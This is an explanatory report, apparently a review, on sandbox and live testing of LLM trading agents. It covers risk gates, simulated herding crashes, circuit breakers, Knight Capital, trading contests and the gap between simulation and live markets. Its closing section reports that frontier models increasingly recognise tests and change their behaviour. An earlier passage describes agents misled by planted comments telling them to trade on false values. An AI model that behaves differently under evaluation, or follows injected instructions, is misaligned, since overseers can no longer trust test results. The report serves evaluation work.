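The comparison with buy-and-hold also overstates the effect of the risk gate. When Xue removed only the gate, the average drawdown rose by just 1.5 points and the return improved by 4.5 points. Most of the 24.3-point reduction in drawdown came from the trading rules.

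### Telling a model what the risk gate did

Xue's experiments on language models tested whether an agent trades more sensibly when told how the gate changed its earlier orders. Five models made 52 weekly decisions on the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether. Their prompts included true reports from the risk system, invented reports in the same format, or no reports. The intent gap below is the total difference, late in the run, between the portfolio weights a model wanted and those the gate approved. A smaller gap means the model needed less correction.

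| Model | Return, true reports | Return, no reports | Intent gap, true reports | Intent gap, no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | −31.2% | 0.462 | 0.519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | −24.6% | 0.235 | 0.531 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | −30.6% | 0.596 | 0.573 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | −29.4% | 0.546 | 0.592 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | −26.6% | 0.504 | 0.615 |

With true reports, returns improved for three models and the intent gap improved for four, but only GPT-5.5 and Claude improved on both. Gemini requested far less correction but lost more money, while Kimi showed the opposite pattern.

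Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be noise. Elsewhere, the paper gives Gemini's return with true reports as −19.9 per cent instead of −30.8. This 10.9-point gap is larger than the apparent effect of the reports, and using the −19.9 figure would make the reports look helpful. A tester would need repeated runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

All five models also set smaller target positions by the end of the run, whether they received real reports, invented reports or none. The market or their own losses, rather than anything learned from the reports, may therefore have made them more cautious.

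However, false reports can mislead an agent. Xue falsely told three models that the risk system had repeatedly blocked their orders and found severe violations. Gemini and Claude reduced their target exposure late in the run by 13.5% and 10.0% of their capital. GPT-5.5 reduced its target by 3.5%, slightly less than the difference between its two published results with true reports. A sandbox test should therefore include a wrong or outdated risk report and check whether the agent compares it with its actual portfolio.

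The gate can also hide the orders the model proposed. In a replay of the 2022 fall in technology shares, GPT-5.5 lost 2.7 per cent whether the reports it received were true, invented or absent. The gate's corrections amounted to more than 90 per cent of the exposure the model proposed, so the return reflects the gate more than GPT-5.5's decisions. In another test, the model proposed putting 160 per cent of its capital into two classes of Alphabet shares whose prices move almost identically, and the gate cut this to less than 10 per cent. A tester has to record orders before and after the gate, because the results may otherwise not show a dangerous change in the model.

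### Cash as safety, and cash as danger

In all three studies, a few sentences in the prompt could greatly change an agent's trades, but the effect differed between models. The studies differ on whether a move into cash is desirable. FinPersona-Bench rewards a conservative agent for holding cash. Wang and Saxena treat selling a whole position as dangerous because many agents doing so together can crash a market, so the same sale could pass one test and fail the other. A mandate for a crisis should therefore specify how quickly an agent may sell as well as how much cash it should hold.

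The two studies also report different changes in risk-taking over time. Safder and colleagues describe agents that take more risk as their mandate loses influence, while the target exposure of Xue's models fell in all 15 runs. Xue's prompts included a summary of up to 52 past decisions, so they come closer to testing the effect of accumulated context. But the studies used different markets and instructions, and neither isolates the effect of a longer history.

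The most consistent result is the sale of whole positions after the SEC headline, which appeared in all three models and under several prompts. The effect of reminders is much less consistent. Safder and colleagues write that weaker models in the Claude family were more vulnerable in the crash, but the benefit of reminders did not change steadily with model size. Reminders improved the drawdown score by 66 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 38 per cent for Opus 4.6, the largest. They helped GPT-5 mini in all three markets but made GPT-5.4 mini perform worse in the crash and the bubble. A firm that switched from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 mini and kept its prompt could therefore lose money because of reminders that had previously helped.

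## Experiments with many AI traders in one market

A trading agent can pass every test on its own and still cause a crash when many copies of it hold the same stock. Suppose an agent owns 300 shares and sells them all on bad news, in a market where each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. Its sale lowers the price by 12 cents. If 400 copies read the same news and sell in the same second, the price falls by $48. Spreading the sales over several minutes gives buyers time to place orders, but agents that have not yet sold then receive the falling price as an input, and some may sell because of it. A tester has to run the whole population in one simulated market to see this.

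### Hundreds of agents, three shocks

Wang and Saxena built such a market for FARSIGHT, using the decisions they had measured in single agents. One share trades for an hour in steps of a second, and its true value stays at $100. Each second, the price changes by

Δp = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 a share and rises up to fivefold as volatility over the last minute increases. The noise has a standard deviation of one cent. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.

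These value traders determine how much steady selling the market can absorb. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles 200/80 = $2.50 below the true value, where the value traders buy 200 shares a second. The impact λ affects how quickly the price gets there but not where it settles.

Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as the TradingAgents design took to make one. The agents decide at staggered times. For each decision, the software draws an answer from the frequencies measured for one of the three models, interpolating between the market states in the grid. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

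One of three shocks begins in minute ten:

- A fake headline about an SEC investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1 per cent.
- A small sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6 per cent.
- A large sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowers it by 9.2 per cent, about as much as US indices fell in the 2010 flash crash.

Wang and Saxena ran each setting with 50 seeds and averaged the deepest fall below $100:

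| | Fake headline | Small sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents following Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents following DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents following Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

Luna's agents ignore price changes, so they don't add to either sale. But they crash the market after the headline as badly as the others do, which a firm would miss if it tested only falling prices. Gemini's agents buy during each price fall, which offsets some of their selling.

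Flash crashes, which Wang and Saxena define as falls of at least 5 per cent, quickly become more common as agents are added. After the headline, one occurred in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150, 92 per cent with 200 and 100 per cent with 300. The 300 agents together held only 90,000 shares, fewer than in the small sale that the market absorbs.

The difference comes from how quickly the shares reach the market. With 400 agents, about 112,000 shares arrive within 240 seconds, or 467 a second. At that rate, the price would settle about 5.8 per cent below its value. The simulated fall was deeper, probably because 300-share orders sometimes arrive close together while λ is rising.

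The agents' own investors bear the losses. During the large sale, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 66 per cent of their investors' shares at prices at least 5 per cent below the true value, and the investors ended 6.9 per cent behind someone who had held their shares. A faster model would have made these losses worse. When the agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, they sold sooner as the price fell, which deepened the fall to 35.9 per cent.

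The simulation mostly uses stored answers, and a model queried live might react differently to a crash it had helped cause. To check, Wang and Saxena queried Luna live for each agent's decisions in the ten minutes after the headline, which took 10,003 calls. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400, the same as with stored answers. They checked only the headline, and Luna is the model that does not react to prices, so the check gives little evidence of how DeepSeek would behave in a long fall.

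### Freezing orders, and stop-losses that sell

Wang and Saxena then added three controls outside the model. A fast freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute change. A hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position, and caps its holding at 300 shares. A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The figures are for 400 DeepSeek agents:

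| Control | Fake headline | Small sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze works so well partly because it is very sensitive. Given the noise in this market, a fall of roughly 20 cents in a minute triggers it, so it acts before most of the agents' orders arrive. The loss limit is slower after the headline because the agents sell before any of them has lost money, and 6 per cent of those runs still crashed. The source check does nothing against falling prices, and it can fail if a second outlet copies the first. When it missed half of 400 agents, 88 per cent of headline runs crashed.

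When an agent breaches a limit, it has to stop trading but keep its shares. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the loss reaches 3 per cent, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. If every agent bought at about $100, all their stop-losses would trigger near $97. At the highest price impact, one order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 60 cents, so the first few sales trigger the next ones. The other 50 runs were probably those with Luna agents and the small sale, where a fall of 2.6 per cent would not have triggered the stop-losses. Real investors buy at different prices and set different triggers, so a real cascade would probably be less abrupt.

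The freeze did not prevent a collapse in any of the 150 runs with the large sale, because stop-loss sales bypassed it. A broker that offers both a freeze and stop-losses should therefore test them together.

Even in an hour without a shock, the freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own trades move the price. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut this to 0.2 halts for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. At that threshold, the freeze and loss limit together still kept every fall within 1.5 points of the fall in the market without agents.

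A freeze could also trap investors in a share whose true value has dropped. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the true value by 8 per cent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 per cent below the new value, and their investors did 4.2 to 5.9 points worse than if they had held. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 per cent of the new value. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulation gives its value traders the new value at once, whereas nobody has that information after real news.

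US exchanges have a price band for individual shares, called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulation, the price cannot move more than 5 per cent from its average over the last five minutes, and if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Trading never paused in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell 8.2 per cent. The band was more useful in the large sale, where it reduced the fall from 17.3 per cent to 12.9. But a pause also stops the buyers, while the agents' orders queue until trading resumes.

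### What depends on depth and on identical agents

The results rest on assumptions about the market and about how alike the agents are, and Wang and Saxena varied these one at a time with the DeepSeek policy:

| Setting | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents | Large sale, no agents | Large sale, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original market | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
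| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Half as many value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Impact does not rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| All three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |

A deeper market mainly raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the crash returned in at least 96 per cent of runs when the number of agents rose in proportion, from 300 to 600, 1,500 and 3,000. However, the agents need a thin market to amplify the small sale. With twice as many value traders, 400 agents deepened the resulting price fall from 1.3 to only 2.2 per cent.

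Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents are about 1 per cent of the AI trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. But each agent owns $30,000 of the same share. If a typical customer owned $3,000 of it, the same amount of selling would take 15,000 accounts, about a tenth of the total, all acting on one model's decisions.

Timing matters more than the mix of models. When each agent had its own decision cycle, 400 agents rarely caused a crash, but 600 caused one in 97 per cent of runs. Splitting each sale into four orders over a cycle prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. An execution model between the agent and the exchange would therefore raise the safe number of agents but not remove the limit.

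The controls were also tested under favorable conditions, since every agent had them. If only half of 800 agents trading a share use the freeze, the other 400 can presumably still crash its price after a headline, and a careful broker cannot prevent this alone.

Finally, the value traders have unlimited money and never leave, so the simulated price always recovers. This may also make the crashes milder than real ones, in which buyers disappear.

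### When herding empties one side of the book

*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (Novotny, 2026) shows how imitation can leave a market with no buyers or no sellers. The simulated traders follow simple rules and use no AI. Some place orders at random around the share's true value, which keeps the order book supplied with orders. The others are herders, who buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Novotny varied the share of herders from 0 to 90 per cent and the strength of their reaction from 0 to 1, and ran each of the 42 combinations for 150,000 events.

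When 90 per cent of traders were herders reacting at full strength, one side of the order book was empty about 34 per cent of the time. This could start without a large seller or bad news. The problem began at a herder share of about 55 per cent when the reaction strength was 0.6, and at 36 per cent when it was 1. It grew smoothly from there, without a crash.

More herders also mean fewer traders who supply the order book, so it could empty even without imitation. Novotny therefore repeated every combination with the herders' buy and sell decisions shuffled at random. The book never became one-sided in these runs, so imitation was responsible for the one-sided books in the original runs. A test of AI agents could use the same control. If a crash still occurs when the tester randomises the direction of the agents' orders, their agreement did not cause it.

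In another experiment, Novotny gave herders a price signal from a separate market, adjusted to influence them just as strongly. The order book was then one-sided far less often. Most of the damage came from herders reacting to price moves they had caused themselves, and a replay removes this feedback.

The average spread was narrower in the stressed market than in the calm one, about 1.75 ticks compared with 3.1. The spread is defined only when there are both buy and sell orders, so a tester who looked only at the spread could mistake the stressed market for a healthy one.

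### Do AI traders think alike?

How much of this applies to AI depends on how similar the agents' decisions are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, approached this by splitting each trade into two parts. One responds to the gap between the price and the share's true value, and the other is everything left over. If the leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between N agents, the variance of their average is

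(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. No matter how many such models trade, their leftover decisions cancel out only as well as those of about two independent traders. Wang and Saxena cite a stronger case, in which ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

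The estimates come from seven language models that each responded to 64 market scenarios five times. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated leftover decisions, whether capability was measured by knowledge-test scores or user ratings. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause.

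The data don't fully support that conclusion. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them form 21 pairs, only three of which are from the same company. The pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they are not independent. A less capable model may give less consistent answers, and this noise alone would lower its correlation with the others. The scenarios also varied analysts' views, recent price trends and volatility. Two models that respond sensibly to the same analyst will have correlated residuals even if neither has made an error, as Ross and colleagues partly acknowledge.

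Agreement among agents can help keep the market price accurate. In their simulated market, the asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 and later drops to $90, and agents receive a noisy estimate of it. The price stayed closer to the true value as language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. It was off by about $1.33 on average with only Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite agents, and by about $2.10 with only Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents.

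Then every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. After the jump to $120, an agent that believed them would put the value at $92 to $96 and sell at $100, when it should buy. With only AI agents in the market, the average error grew to five to seven times that of the random traders. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures whether the agents follow instructions. Each setting was run with only three random seeds.

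This market cannot show how many agents are too many, because it divides the total order flow by the number of traders. A thousand agents who each sell 10 shares move the price no further than ten agents who do the same. FARSIGHT has a threshold because its price responds to the total number of shares.

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, found much less agreement among language models. It used a game in which investors decide whether to withdraw from a mutual fund before its investments mature. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear part of that loss, so each investor has more reason to leave if others do. Everyone should leave if the fund's prospects are very bad and stay if they are very good. Between those extremes, either outcome can sustain itself.

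Language-model investors followed the theory at both extremes. In the middle range, copies given the same prompt formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. When each copy received a slightly different private signal about the fund instead of seeing its prospects directly, their beliefs became more alike and their decisions closely matched the theory.

Q-learning investors, which use a simple form of reinforcement learning, coordinated much better but often on the wrong outcome. Such an investor keeps an estimate Q of what each choice pays, and after every reward r moves it by a fraction α of the error:

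Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose leaving always pays $1.00, while staying pays $1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Staying is better on average, at $1.08. After a run of good results, Q for staying is close to $1.20. With α = 0.2, a single default cuts it to $0.96, so the investor leaves from then on and rarely finds out that staying pays more on average. Anand and colleagues observed this pattern, called the hot stove effect, when they introduced a risk of default. The language models reasoned from expected payoffs and were largely unaffected.

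Anand and colleagues' results differ from those of Ross and colleagues partly because the two teams measured different things. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model before comparing models, which removes most of the variation between copies of the same model. Anand and colleagues studied that variation. The tasks also differed: a report of accounting fraud is a reason to sell, whereas in the middle range of the withdrawal game, the right choice depends on what an agent expects others to do. Agents probably agree most when the information clearly favors one action, as it does in many crises.

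Disagreement between copies also protects a market less than it seems to. If each of 400 agents has a 50 per cent chance of selling, about 200 will sell, give or take ten. In FARSIGHT's market, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 92 per cent of headline runs.

The prompt can make copies of a model act more or less alike. In a stress test by Apte, cited by Wang and Saxena, shared prompts concentrated the actions of language-model traders. Wang and Saxena saw the reverse when they varied the prompts, using the five investor descriptions from their single-model tests. After the headline, 200 DeepSeek agents then crashed the market in only 4 per cent of runs, although 400 still did so every time. The descriptions also caused a new problem with Luna, because the momentum traders among its agents sold as prices fell. With 400 Luna agents, the price fall after the large sale deepened from 9.2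 to 12.7 per cent, whereas without the descriptions the agents had added nothing to it.

### What central banks have done

Central banks discussed these risks before they began testing them. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined a trading model that outperforms people. Investors move their money to it, its rivals leave and the market loses the variety that helps it absorb shocks. Hall said herding was not guaranteed, since models could be as diverse as human traders, but he expected more correlation over the medium term. He also called for internal stop limits and a kill switch. FARSIGHT's results suggest that such limits should halt a model rather than make it sell.

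In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank rejected parliament's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running scenario analysis and simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

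The main public project began in June 2026. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announces a simulated market built by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare fund managers that follow fixed rules with ones that use language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. A BIS poster also lists stress and possible remedies among the project's aims. The project page, last updated on 4 June, lists it as ongoing and contains no results. Because Logos studies how managers divide a portfolio, it may reveal more about slow herding into the same assets than about a crash that lasts minutes.

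Breeden said in her June speech that this work could show which features of an agent's design cause herding, and whether an agent's goals could include the public interest. She also wants AI to change the Bank's system-wide exercises, in which financial firms report over several rounds how they would respond to a crisis and to one another.

The warnings grew stronger in November, when Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). These are judgements about risk, and neither report mentions simulation results.

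Breeden also raised the possibility of a control that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing market-wide halts would not help with a crash in one share. If a company makes up 1 per cent of an index and its price falls 10 per cent, the index falls by only 0.1 per cent, far less than the 7 per cent fall that halts US trading. FARSIGHT cannot test such a control because its market has only one share. A useful test would need agents that trade many shares at once. It would also have to compare stopping all traders with stopping only the AI agents, which leaves other traders free to buy.

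## What live markets show, and how far a sandbox result carries over

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty order router cost Knight Capital $460 million. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The router followed fixed rules and there was no market crisis, but the case is useful here because the release failed even though the new software worked. The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

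The router split customers' orders into smaller ones. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the share counting to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders and reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one.

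When the programme opened, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had the count of filled shares that would have told it to stop. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and another $3.15 billion of unintended short positions. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

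Knight missed several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

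Knight would not have caught this by running a simulated crash on the new code alone. It needed to test what was installed on its servers. Comparing file hashes across the eight servers would have revealed the one that differed, as would sending a flagged test order to each server in an isolated copy of the live system. Sending test orders to the router as a whole is less reliable. If the router picks a server at random for each order, with equal odds, ten orders will all miss the eighth server 26 per cent of the time ((7/8)¹⁰). The SEC names a cheaper remedy, which is to have a second technician check the deployment.

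A kill-switch drill would have limited the damage by showing that the account limit stopped nothing and that staff had no instructions on when to disconnect the router. Test material had already reached Knight's live trading in October 2011, when one desk kept using data from a weekend recovery test for its Monday morning quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

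### Violent markets since 2024

The SEC could reconstruct Knight's failure in detail, but market-wide turmoil is harder to explain because prices don't show which kind of trader moved the market.

On 5 August 2024, Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4 per cent as investors closed positions they had funded by borrowing yen. The VIX jumped above 65 before US exchanges opened, partly because market makers were quoting options with very wide spreads. The wide spreads fit the usual withdrawal of liquidity under stress, but any particular role for AI is conjecture.

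On 7 April 2025, US shares jumped within minutes on a false report that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs, and fell back when the White House denied it. Two days later the president announced a 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent. The speed of the first jump suggests, but doesn't prove, that news-reading software took part. On 10 October 2025, after a US threat of further tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day. The exchanges' liquidation rules explain this selling, whether people or software had opened the positions.

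The record for 2026 is much better, though it comes from a tiny market. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, where 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins (crypto tokens with no underlying business) for 21 days from 26 February. Every agent ran on the same Qwen model and used a customer's real money. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute.

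Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The agents took about 300,000 actions in all, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes, so ten sales may just be a busy spell. Five-minute windows with both buying and selling contained 93 per cent of trades. Copies of one model therefore traded in both directions most of the time, but they rushed in the same direction at least once.

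### Agents that ignored volatility

The same laboratory's second fleet gives more direct evidence on stress response. From June 2026, customers' agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a cryptocurrency's price and have no expiry date. Most accounts held pretend money but traded at live prices. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the asset had been over the previous 24 hours:

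| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |

Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money behind it. To keep risk constant, an agent would have had to cut leverage from 5 to about 0.9 in the most volatile group. These agents didn't change it, because leverage mostly followed a risk setting each customer had chosen in advance.

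Most drift tests look for a change in behaviour, but the fault here was a failure to change. A sandbox test could have found it by using pairs of calm and volatile scenarios and a reference policy that scales positions to risk. The tester would also have had to vary the customers' settings. Positions that combined a momentum strategy with the highest trading frequency made up about 11 per cent of all positions but 62 per cent of liquidations. None of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequencies were liquidated.

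The record probably understates the danger because the simulated accounts paid no slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price) or funding charges, and the software liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. The table records volatility in single assets at different times, so it does not show how the fleet would act if every market fell at once.

### Contests with real money

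Most live trials of language models measure profit. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 asks whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. Ross reports in *Zero alpha* that the models could trade six cryptocurrencies and made a decision every three minutes. A later season used US technology shares and had four contests with different instructions.

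| Trial | Length | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | $10,000 for each of six models | Two made money; the total fell 30% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Two weeks, ending in December 2025 | $10,000 for each of eight models in each of four contests | Six of 32 results were profitable; the total fell by about a third |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days, February to March 2026 | 4,984 ether across 3,505 agents | 16% made money; the median agent lost about half |

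The first row comes from the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which put GPT-5 last with a loss of 59 per cent. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts that loss at 63 per cent. The second row comes from a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor (2026) republished. In the DX Terminal Pro trial, customers withdrew 92 per cent of the ether they had deposited, although the median agent lost half, so a minority of accounts must have done far better than the median.

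Grok 4.20, the winner of season 1.5, made money in all four contests, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). The other seven models made money in only two of 28 attempts. Grok's results are weaker evidence of skill than four independent results would be, because the contests used the same kind of shares over the same fortnight. The trade counts are more interesting for drift testing, since Grok placed 158 trades and Qwen 1,418 under the same prompt.

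Models did better in some trials. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents often beat buying and holding in its live tests, and that one design gained 8.6 per cent on Tesla and 9.5 per cent on the drug company BioMarin. But according to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 AI trading contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

None of these results shows how a model acts in a severe crisis. The first Alpha Arena season, for example, began eight days after the October 2025 crash. A live trial also cannot be rerun, as Wang points out, so firms still need sandboxes whose results hold in real markets.

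### The same systems in simulation and in the market

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested this directly. They ran a backtest (a replay that scores profit), then paper trading with simulated money in a cryptocurrency exchange's own test environment, and finally real trading on the same exchange. Four systems went through all three between 24 August and 21 September 2026:

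| Return over four weeks | Backtest | Paper trading | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, a language model | 6.2% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| LSTM, a neural network | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | −3.6% | 0.3% | −0.8% |
| TRA, a neural network with several predictors | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Bitcoin, bought and held | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% |

The backtest's return differed from the real return by 3.2 percentage points on average. Paper trading, the more realistic test, was only slightly closer at 2.9 points, although it halved the error in the Sharpe ratio. One likely reason paper trading was still off is that the gap between the intended price and the price received was six times as large with real money, while delays grew only from 39 to 47 seconds. For Qwen, part of the difference may be noise, since the real run happened only once.

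The backtest predicted the systems' ranking better than their returns. It ranked all four in the order they finished with real money. A random ordering would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but far from proof.

Rankings from an earlier period were much less reliable. Yu and colleagues chose systems for paper trading based on backtests on 2025 data. All eight of the chosen forecasters that learn from numerical data had made money in the backtests, but only two did so in paper trading from June to September 2026. The other six systems, mostly language models and agents, had all lost money in the backtests but made money in paper trading. The change of market affected the results more than the move from simulation to real orders did. Bitcoin rose during these four weeks and there was no crash, so the systems were not tested in one.

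*CLQT* (2026), a benchmark with both a historical and a live track, suggests treating a backtest as possibly contaminated if its Sharpe ratio exceeds the live one by more than about 0.2. This threshold is too strict, because all four backtests in the table beat their live Sharpe ratios by at least 1.0, including those of three numerical forecasters that trained on data from 2021 to 2023 and cannot have memorised 2026. The rule is weaker still if the two tracks cover different days, because an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over the live track's 18 trading days has a standard error of about √(252/18), or 3.7.

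### Will the next crisis resemble the scenarios?

Passing a sandbox test supports a claim about real markets only under assumptions that the test cannot check. One is that the simulated crises resemble the next real one in the ways that matter to the model. *Market whipsaw spurs calls to rethink buy-side stress-testing* reports that risk specialists from Morgan Stanley and BlackRock called for a rethink of scenario assumptions after a bout of tariff-driven volatility. One of the experts it quotes, Mohamed El Hioum, spoke of "dynamics that play out differently than the past". In April 2025, for example, a real tariff announcement came two days after a false headline. Scenarios in which every such headline is false would reward an agent for ignoring them all, and that agent would have missed the real announcement.

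A tester arguably doesn't have to predict a crisis, because a crisis can affect a model only through its inputs, and the tester can vary those widely. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as volatility, market impact and feed delay, and each has three levels. There are 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of levels at least once. Those scenarios would expose a fault that needs both high volatility and high impact, but they could miss one that needs four conditions together. The flash crash of 2010 combined at least four: nervous investors, a thin order book, a large seller and heavy volume.

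This reply is convincing for an execution model with a dozen numerical inputs, but much weaker for an agent that reads news, because nobody can list every pair of things a headline might contain.

### Other traders may react differently, or adapt

Another assumption is that simulated traders react to a large order as real ones would. Knight's accident offers a rare way to check this. Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 per cent, and more than 20 per cent of the volume in 75 stocks whose prices moved by over 5 per cent. A tester could send similar orders into a simulator. If prices barely move, the simulated traders are too willing to take the other side. However, the accident happened in an ordinary market, and market makers might have left much sooner in a crisis.

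Varying how readily the simulated market makers withdraw also helps, because a result that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on one guess about their behavior.

Even if a simulator reproduces traders' reactions correctly, those reactions may change once the model is released. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that relationships estimated from past data can break when a government changes its policy, because people adapt to the new one. This warning, known as the Lucas critique, applies to trading too, because releasing a model changes the market that other traders face. A simulator calibrated on last year's orders reflects how traders behaved before they encountered the model.

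For example, suppose an execution model sells 1,000 shares every five minutes, and buyers want 200 at $99.99, 300 at $99.98, 500 at $99.97 and 500 at $99.96. Each order costs $23 relative to selling at the $100.00 midpoint. After a week, a rival notices the pattern and sells 500 shares just before each order. The model then has to sell at $99.97 and $99.96, which raises its cost to $35. A sandbox test that passed the model at $23 was accurate until the rival changed its trading, but now understates the cost by $12.

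Other traders' adaptation to a model probably matters less during a crash. Learning a model's habits takes time, and a crash can be over in minutes, so most traders fall back on limits they set beforehand. They also have little reason to adapt to a model that trades little. Neither point holds for a model with thousands of users, because their combined orders are worth studying. A firm with such a model can freeze it, train a simulated rival to profit from it, and use the rival's profit as a rough measure of how predictable the model is.

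### When a model recognises a test

A language model might also behave differently because it has worked out that the market is simulated. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden mentioned evidence that some models act differently in testing than in real-life scenarios, though she was speaking about AI models in general, not trading agents. Her source was the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

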